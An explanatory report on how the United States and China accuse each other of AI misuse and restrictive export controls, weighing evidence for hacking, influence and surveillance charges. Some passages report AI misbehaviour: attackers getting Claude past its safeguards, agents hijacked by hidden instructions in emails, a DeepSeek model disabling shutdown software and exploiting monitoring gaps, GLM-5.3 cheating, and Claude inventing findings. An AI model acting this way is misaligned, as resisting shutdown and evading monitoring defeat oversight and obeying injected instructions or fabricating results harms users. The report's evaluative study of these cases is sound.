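# How the United States and China accuse each other over AI: misuse, restrictive controls and the prospects for safety cooperation

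## What are the United States and China accusing each other of?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government accuses the other of abusing the technology. American officials say that China uses AI for hacking and other harmful purposes, and that Chinese companies copy American models. Chinese officials say that the United States uses security as a pretext for holding back a competitor, and that it also misuses AI. The two governments have also held talks on AI risk, first in 2024 and again in 2026, sometimes within days of a new accusation.

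Both complaints had already come up at the first official talks on AI between the two countries, held behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Six months earlier, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit near San Francisco that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. After the Geneva talks, each government published its own summary, or readout.

The American readout, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), makes its accusation in one sentence of its three paragraphs. Watson, who spoke for the National Security Council, wrote that the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", the People's Republic of China. The Chinese government's website gave its side in English by carrying *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), an article from CGTN, the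 state broadcaster's international arm. In that account, the Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and repression" aimed at China's AI. Other English versions use the milder phrase "restrictions and pressure", including the website Geopolitechs' translation of the foreign ministry's WeChat post and PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Since "repression" suggests police while "pressure" suggests bargaining, it would be a mistake to infer much from either word.

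The two readouts are similar in tone ("candid and constructive" in one, "in-depth, professional and constructive" in the other) but have little else in common. They even use different names for the earlier summit, Woodside in the American readout and San Francisco in the Chinese one. Watson gave no example of misuse, the Chinese officials named no particular restriction, and neither side mentioned the other's complaint. Watson described open lines of communication as part of managing competition responsibly, while the Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Geopolitechs summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

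Both complaints could be true. China could be using AI to break into foreign networks while American trade rules also protect American companies. Evidence for one charge does not refute the other, though officials on both sides often respond to an accusation with one of their own.

### Controls and models

The "restrictions" to which China objected are mainly export controls, which forbid the transfer of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most sought-after ones. An American rule restricting exports of advanced chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American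 technology only with a licence. It added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019. A Chinese company that isn't on the list may still be unable to buy a top Nvidia chip, because the chip rule covers the whole country.

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the most powerful, and describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on computers they control. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the model without giving them a copy of it.

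The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can run or modify it. The developer can't cut off someone who misuses the model, as it could with an API customer, because it can't take back parameters that people have already downloaded. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) presents the country's open models as a sign of good faith. In *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson pointed out that American businesses are free to use them too.

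### Four charges

A misuse charge is an accusation that the other country uses AI, or lets others use it, for harmful ends such as cyberattack, repression or reckless military action. A restriction charge is an accusation that the other country's AI rules exist to hold back competitors rather than to protect security. In Geneva, the Americans accused China of misuse and the Chinese accused the United States of restriction. The Chinese side has since made both charges, and China has drafted AI export controls of its own, so each country could now accuse the other of either misuse or restriction.

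| | Misuse | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| American charge against China | Hackers tied to China used an AI tool to break into US government agencies (December 2026) | China's draft export controls on 23 AI technologies would be the obvious target (October 2026), but American officials have hardly pressed the charge |
| Chinese charge against the United States | American models with strong hacking abilities endanger China's critical infrastructure (September 2026) | New American limits on AI chips are "economic coercion" (November 2026) |

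In the newest American example, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using advanced AI tools against several government agencies and reaching sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the hackers used a tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets its users target many organisations in quick succession. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks, declined to comment. Beijing routinely denies such allegations. So far, US officials have shared their suspicion with reporters but have not made a formal charge with published evidence.

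Beijing's nearest equivalent is a warning about what American models could do. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article listing six major risks from AI. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and write malicious code. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, as Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chinese officials do accuse the United States of carrying out cyberattacks. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, quotes Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accusing the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the centre that keeps China's national time. But Lin did not link the alleged attack to AI.

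China's complaint about restrictive controls is the easiest of the four accusations to document. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access", intended to stop Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips from training advanced models on chips rented in data centres abroad. Its requirements include licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's current name for AI. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

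China's foreign and commerce ministries responded the next day in nearly the same words, accusing the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the result "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual phrase for American law that reaches into dealings between China and third countries. The commerce ministry's spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

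The last cell of the table is nearly empty. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing cited national security, according to the headline of PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). No named American official appears to have accused China of protectionism (using state power to shield domestic firms from foreign competition) over the proposal, though one easily could. The accusation would be awkward for the US government because it also defends its own controls on national security grounds.

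US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, meaning that they train AI models on the outputs of other, usually stronger, models. This prominent accusation doesn't fit neatly into any of the four cells. US officials treat the practice as theft, while China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) says it is ordinary in the industry and that Washington has politicised it to suppress competition.

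The charges also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Governments publish their export rules, so nobody disputes that the November chip rule exists, and the argument is over its motive. Hackers work in secret, so anyone assessing a misuse charge must first establish whether the misuse happened, who did it and whether AI made any difference. The people best placed to know usually work for one of the two governments.

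### Who speaks for each government

Most of the American statements come from the White House, the Commerce Department and the security agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology. Its director, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April 2026 accusing actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The Commerce Department writes export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security and tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The security agencies publish warnings, such as the one on 8 September 2026 in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI jointly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious" distillation,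 according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The Treasury mostly negotiates with China. On 20 September, twelve days after that advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that an AI dialogue was in place and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Two months later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

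In China, MOFCOM runs export controls and answers most American charges about AI trade, while the foreign ministry replies to almost anything at its regular press briefings. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, had a seat in Geneva, and publishes the journal in which Chen's article appeared. Chen's own ministry, the Ministry of State Security, runs intelligence and the secret police. Much of what these bodies tell the outside world is published by Xinhua or the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, but these outlets also quote people who do not speak for the government. In *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), for example, Xiao Xinguang accuses Western countries of turning AI into a weapon. Xiao is chief software architect at the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy, so his opinion is not a Chinese government charge.

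The officials in charge of the talks have changed since Geneva. In 2024 the State Department and the National Security Council led for the United States, and Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official, led for China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026, with few public details. The talks took place in September, within the two countries' regular trade consultations. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) called them the "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same ministry therefore negotiates over AI risk for China, denounces American chip rules and drafts China's own. In its September reply on distillation, it offered constructive and professional discussions, then threatened "resolute countermeasures"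 in the next paragraph.

When Xi visited Washington later that month, the presidents went further and agreed on a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They met for the third time that year in Shenzhen in November, three days after the new chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly.

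### Main events, October 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: An American rule on advanced chips for China takes effect.
- 14 May 2024: The two governments hold their first official AI talks, in Geneva.
- 23 April 2026: The White House science office accuses China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and revive the idea of AI talks.
- 8 September 2026: Three US security agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies of malicious distillation.
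- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington; the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- 16 October 2026: China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced AI chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree to keep humans involved in military AI decisions.
- 4 December 2026: The New York Times reports suspected Chinese use of an AI hacking tool against US agencies.

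## What misuse of AI does Washington attribute to China, and how strong is the evidence?

American officials connect China with cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, military uses of AI, and open-weight models that others can abuse. The evidence varies considerably, partly because "China" can mean several different actors. A state hacking unit works for the Chinese government, but a company that publishes a model with weak safeguards may be acting only for itself. If an Iranian hacker or a criminal gang then downloads the model, the company and the government may not know about it. A high score on a hacking test is evidence of what someone could do with a model, but not that anyone has done it. Officials often combine all of this in a sentence or two without making these distinctions.

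### Cyber operations

The most detailed public case came from an American company, Anthropic, rather than from Washington. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected that September, in which attackers used the company's own model, Claude, against about 30 organisations. They included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to a live attack.

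Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The company had "high confidence" in that attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but it published no grounds for it. Its report includes nothing about the attackers' language, working hours, infrastructure or links to known groups, which are the usual clues. Anthropic may well have had good reasons, since it could examine the attackers' accounts and their exchanges with Claude. It shared information with the authorities, but the public cannot check the attribution from what it published.

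Several specialists questioned Anthropic's account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces defenders would need to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, another security expert, told Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected Anthropic of trying, for commercial reasons, to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic's own account lends the doubters some support. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

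Still, Anthropic was admitting that people had got past its safeguards, which a company would have little reason to invent. The report is good evidence that somebody used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state was behind it. Beijing usually answers hacking charges by saying that it opposes cyberattacks and that its accusers have no proof, and there is indeed no public proof of who ran GTG-1002. Nor is there public proof of who was behind the suspected breach of American agencies in December 2026.

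### The French supermarkets

Treasury Secretary Bessent has made a bolder claim with less evidence. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers broke into the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets, started continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50 degrees Celsius. They hit about 700 sites and caused at least 15 fires, according to *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A month later, in a speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, Bessent said of the attack, "That was a Chinese model." He added that Chinese models are dangerous because they have no guardrails. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), a Global Times article, reports the remarks, citing Bloomberg.

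French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot blamed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps for the supermarket cyberattack, and Paris prosecutors are investigating the leader of one of its hacking units. They cited the use of Farsi and internet addresses tied to devices in Iran, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). Iran denies the accusations. Neither Barrot nor the prosecutors mentioned an AI model in the findings Xinhua reported.

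Bessent put the number of shops at 150 but did not name the model or explain how anyone had identified it. American intelligence may know more than the French have published. But International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI, Claims It Facilitated Cyberattacks* (2026) says the claim has not yet been independently substantiated. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University whom Yin interviewed, made much the same objection and called for technical analysis instead of political accusations.

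Even if Bessent is right, the attack would still be Iran's, carried out with a tool that anyone could have downloaded for free. Iranian hackers also use American models, and the evidence for that is better. Google found that they used its chatbot much more heavily than Chinese, Russian or North Korean hackers did, according to the Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT*. OpenAI told the newspaper that Iran-linked users mostly wanted help with research, translation and computer code, and that its models with safeguards gave them no new hacking abilities. OpenAI can ban such users, while the developer of an open-weight model can't. That difference matters for how companies release models, but it isn't evidence that Beijing was involved in the attack.

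Bessent raised the subject again on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. The Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, contains no example. In June Bessent had told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). If he believes that, he has an obvious reason to promote claims that Chinese models are dangerous. The claims could still be true, but so far he has offered the public no evidence for them.

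### Influence campaigns

OpenAI has published more than the American government about Chinese influence campaigns that use AI. Its threat reports describe accounts it has banned and what their users were asking for. In February 2025 it described a network that used ChatGPT to work on software for monitoring posts about protests in the West. The users claimed to be passing the results to Chinese authorities, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Another network wrote Spanish-language articles critical of the United States and got them into Latin American news outlets.

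OpenAI's report of June 2025 covered ten operations that misused its models, four of them probably from China. One of the four produced social media comments in bulk and also used ChatGPT to write performance reviews, which suggests that its staff answered to managers. Most of these operations reached few real people. By February 2026 OpenAI had a case with a closer link to the Chinese state. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked for help editing reports on such operations, which implied that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

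Outsiders can look up some of the posts and articles, but the link to China usually depends on records that only OpenAI holds. OpenAI is also an American company with an interest in showing that it polices its service well. Its reports are still more persuasive than a bare accusation, because they include concrete cases and often make the operations look rather feeble. They show people who appear to work for or with the Chinese state using AI to write propaganda faster, but there is much less evidence that the propaganda works.

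American officials' second complaint about influence concerns the answers Chinese models give ordinary users. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that models from DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

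Chinese law requires public AI services to respect the party's political limits, so a company can produce this effect just by obeying the rules at home. A later test fits that explanation. CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. If Moonshot had designed the model to win over foreigners, one would expect higher figures in the other three languages.

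### Surveillance and repression

Washington's oldest charge, and the one with the strongest evidence, is that China uses AI to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over this repression. They were 20 police bodies and eight companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii.

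Outsiders could check much of this. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of an app that the Xinjiang police used and had specialists reverse-engineer it. The app fed a central database that flagged people for investigation, sometimes for reasons as ordinary as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the neighbours. Beijing denied any human rights problem in Xinjiang and presented its policies as counter-terrorism, but it did not convincingly explain the app. The misuse took place, and the actor was plainly the Chinese state, with Chinese firms as its suppliers. It is less clear how much of the misuse depended on AI, since police can do a great deal of harm with a database and simple rules.

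Newer language models could make this kind of work easier. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently with ties to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would track Uyghurs' movements by combining travel bookings with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the system.

American analysts also worry about exports. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, says Iran's progress in AI appears to be tied to foreign partnerships, including Russian and Chinese surveillance technology. This leaves open whether the Chinese state arranged the sales or companies made them on their own.

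### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

In June 2025 an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. As evidence, the official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and of organisations in the Chinese defence industry, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. Reuters could not verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

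Procurement records can be good evidence, because outsiders can often read them and the buyers did not write them for a foreign audience. The 150 mentions of DeepSeek support the claim that China's armed forces want to use its models, but they are weaker evidence that the company itself helps them. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military institute can run one on its own computers, or ask a contractor to set it up, without ever speaking to the company. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had done this with Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and few people concluded that Meta was aiding the PLA. The alleged services to research institutes matter far more in judging whether DeepSeek helps the military, but the official produced no contract.

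The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is fairly alarmed about Chinese AI but measured about its military use. It considers the leading Chinese models good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but finds that China's armed forces have not deployed them widely, because the models use a lot of energy and respond slowly. This account comes from a Chinese summary of the CNAS report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The Chinese editors warned readers that the report showed how Americans speculate about China and did not represent objective fact. Their introduction described its talk of security threats as a way to lobby for suppressing China.

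The Pentagon has formally labelled Chinese technology firms as military companies. Beijing responded on 22 June 2026 by putting ten American organisations on its export control list and barring 46 American companies from government procurement, according to 观察者网. The procurement ban was an explicit response to the Pentagon's labels, but it provides no evidence about which Chinese firms serve the PLA.

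### Open-weight models and weak safeguards

CAISI has published the most thorough American evidence about Chinese models. It runs each model on benchmarks, which are sets of standard tasks, and compares the scores with those of American models. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 19 benchmarks. CAISI (2026) later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

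| Chinese model and date of test | Main American comparison | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak; American models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on the Cybench benchmark; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | No result published |
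| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 32% on hacking puzzles; GPT-5.5 scored 71% | No result published |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21.4% on building working exploits; Mythos Preview scored 57.2% | Refused most openly malicious requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The most capable American models | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack, on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not prevent attempts at offensive tasks |

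A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

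CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations, to compare models that took different tests. It gives each model *i* an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's published scale, which covers software, science and mathematics as well as hacking, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier.

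One reason to be wary of CAISI is that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees it, used its first DeepSeek evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests themselves are more credible than his statement. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. Anyone with enough computing power can download the models and repeat the public tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reached similar conclusions, finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier.

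In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI compared the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra filters that the developers run on their own servers. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on CAISI's servers, without anything Z.ai might add to its online service, and warned that results from that service could differ. The comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can obtain, but a poorer test of how much care Z.ai takes compared with an American company.

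None of these evaluations documents misuse, because CAISI's staff played the attackers and the victims were simulated. The results show weak safeguards but some improvement. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose. Bessent's claim that Chinese models have no guardrails is therefore an exaggeration. Yet GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when the request wasn't openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals entirely.

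Lutnick's two complaints are also in tension. If Chinese models are well behind at hacking, they are less useful than American ones to an attacker, at least one who can get past the American safeguards. The gap may not be reassuring for long. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. In tests by Japan's AI safety institute, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, break instructions.

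Chinese testers have also found problems, which makes the concerns hard to dismiss as an American smear. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine medium risk and only four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In October 2026, a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions. During long tasks, however, the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

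Chinese developers disclose very little about their safety testing. The American research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6 per cent) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had results published by launch day. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies may have run tests and kept the results private. A foreign business deciding whether to use a model can't consult any unpublished results.

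Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August 2026, and presented their eventual release as a benefit to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release. The claim about defenders has some support. Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many open models, had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models hindered its work.

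## What misuse of AI does Beijing attribute to the United States, and how strong is the evidence?

Chinese officials accuse the United States of hacking Chinese infrastructure, selling chips with hidden controls, using AI recklessly in war and building models that put other countries' networks at risk. The two hacking accusations that Beijing has publicised most involve little or no AI. The accusation about war has the strongest evidence, but most of it comes from American journalists and officers rather than from Beijing.

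### Harbin and the national time centre

On 15 April 2025 police in the north-eastern city of Harbin offered a reward for information on three alleged American agents. They accused the three of attacking "key information infrastructure" during the Asian Winter Games, held in the city that February. AFP's *China accuses US spies of Asian Winter Games cyberattacks* (2025) names them as Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson. All three allegedly worked for the NSA's Office of Tailored Access Operations, which breaks into foreign networks. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, by Chen, Master and Lee for Reuters, reports that Huawei was also an alleged target and that China said it had raised its concerns with Washington.

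Chinese investigators said they had counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad. Experts from the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center told Global Times (2025) that they had traced internet addresses to the NSA unit, and that the University of California and Virginia Tech had also taken part. According to TechRadar's *Chinese police accuse NSA of 'advanced' cyberattacks*, the police also said the attackers had used "pre-installed" Windows malware.

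None of this explains how the investigators linked a list of addresses to three named people. An internet address identifies a machine, and spies often work through other people's machines, which might be how two universities came under suspicion. The total of 270,000 is also hard to interpret because automated probes reach almost any large public network.

The claim about AI is the most tentative part of the case. In *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, Cui (2025) writes that the attacks were "most likely assisted by artificial intelligence" and mentions "strong indications" of it. Investigators who see only the victim's side of an attack would struggle to go further. Anthropic could estimate how much of the GTG-1002 operation Claude had carried out because it had the attackers' exchanges with the model. The Harbin police had no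 such records, but the rest of their case does not depend on whether AI was used.

DW's *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (2025) notes that the accusation also came as the two countries were entering a trade war. That may explain why Beijing went public when it did, but it is not evidence for or against the attacks having happened.

Six months later, on 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and maintains Beijing Time. The ministry said that the attacks began in 2022 and that the agency had stolen information from employees' phones by exploiting flaws in the messaging service of an unnamed foreign phone brand. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), the ministry said the agency then used 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" on the centre's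 internal networks. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) lists failed communications, disrupted financial systems, power cuts and failed space launches among the possible consequences of wrong time signals, but the ministry did not report that any of these had happened.

At first the ministry published no technical evidence, as the security company Rescana (2025) noted. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, then released a good deal of it in a report. *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*, by Efficient Ops, summarises that report. CNCERT named several families of malware, including Back_eleven, eHome_0cx and New_Dsz_Implant, and listed internet addresses that the attackers had used to control them. It also gave dates, such as 3 August 2023 to 24 March 2024 for the installation of an early version of Back_eleven.

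This is better evidence than the Harbin police offered, because defenders elsewhere can search their own networks for the same traces. Anthropic left this kind of detail out of its report on GTG-1002. Linking the malware to the NSA is harder. The "Dsz" in one of the names appears to refer to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking toolkit that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. Similar code would point towards the NSA, but anyone could have studied and copied the toolkit since the leak.

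The charge is still plausible, because the NSA has targeted important Chinese networks before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, showed that it had broken into Huawei's servers. The American embassy did not directly address the Time Service allegations. Feng reports that in August 2026 Lin Jian of the Chinese foreign ministry complained that Washington had still not responded. Intelligence agencies rarely confirm or deny such allegations, so the silence is weak evidence either way.

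Nothing in the published account of the Time Service case involves AI, so it belongs in the wider argument over hacking.

China's foreign ministry made an explicit charge about AI and hacking in March 2026. Press reports said that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws it could exploit in a conflict. Asked about the reports, spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure "even before the development of AI" and that Beijing had complained through several channels. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) records the exchange. AI is central to this charge, but Mao added no evidence to the press reports, which concerned talks about future partnerships, not an operation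 that had taken place.

### Nvidia's H20 chips

China's charge against Nvidia concerned the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company designed for China to comply with American export rules. The Commerce Department stopped its sale there in April 2025, and the Trump administration allowed sales to resume in July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

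On 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged "backdoor security risks" and hand over documents. A back door is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

The regulator gave two reasons for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already "mature", in Geopolitechs' translation. The first is accurate. The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location tracking in export-restricted AI chips. Its supporters wanted to stop smuggling.

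But neither reason is evidence about the H20. The bill was only a proposal, and if anything it suggests that the chips did not already have the trackers its sponsors wanted. The experts' alleged remarks were about what Nvidia could build. CTV News reported that Nvidia denied the charge, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

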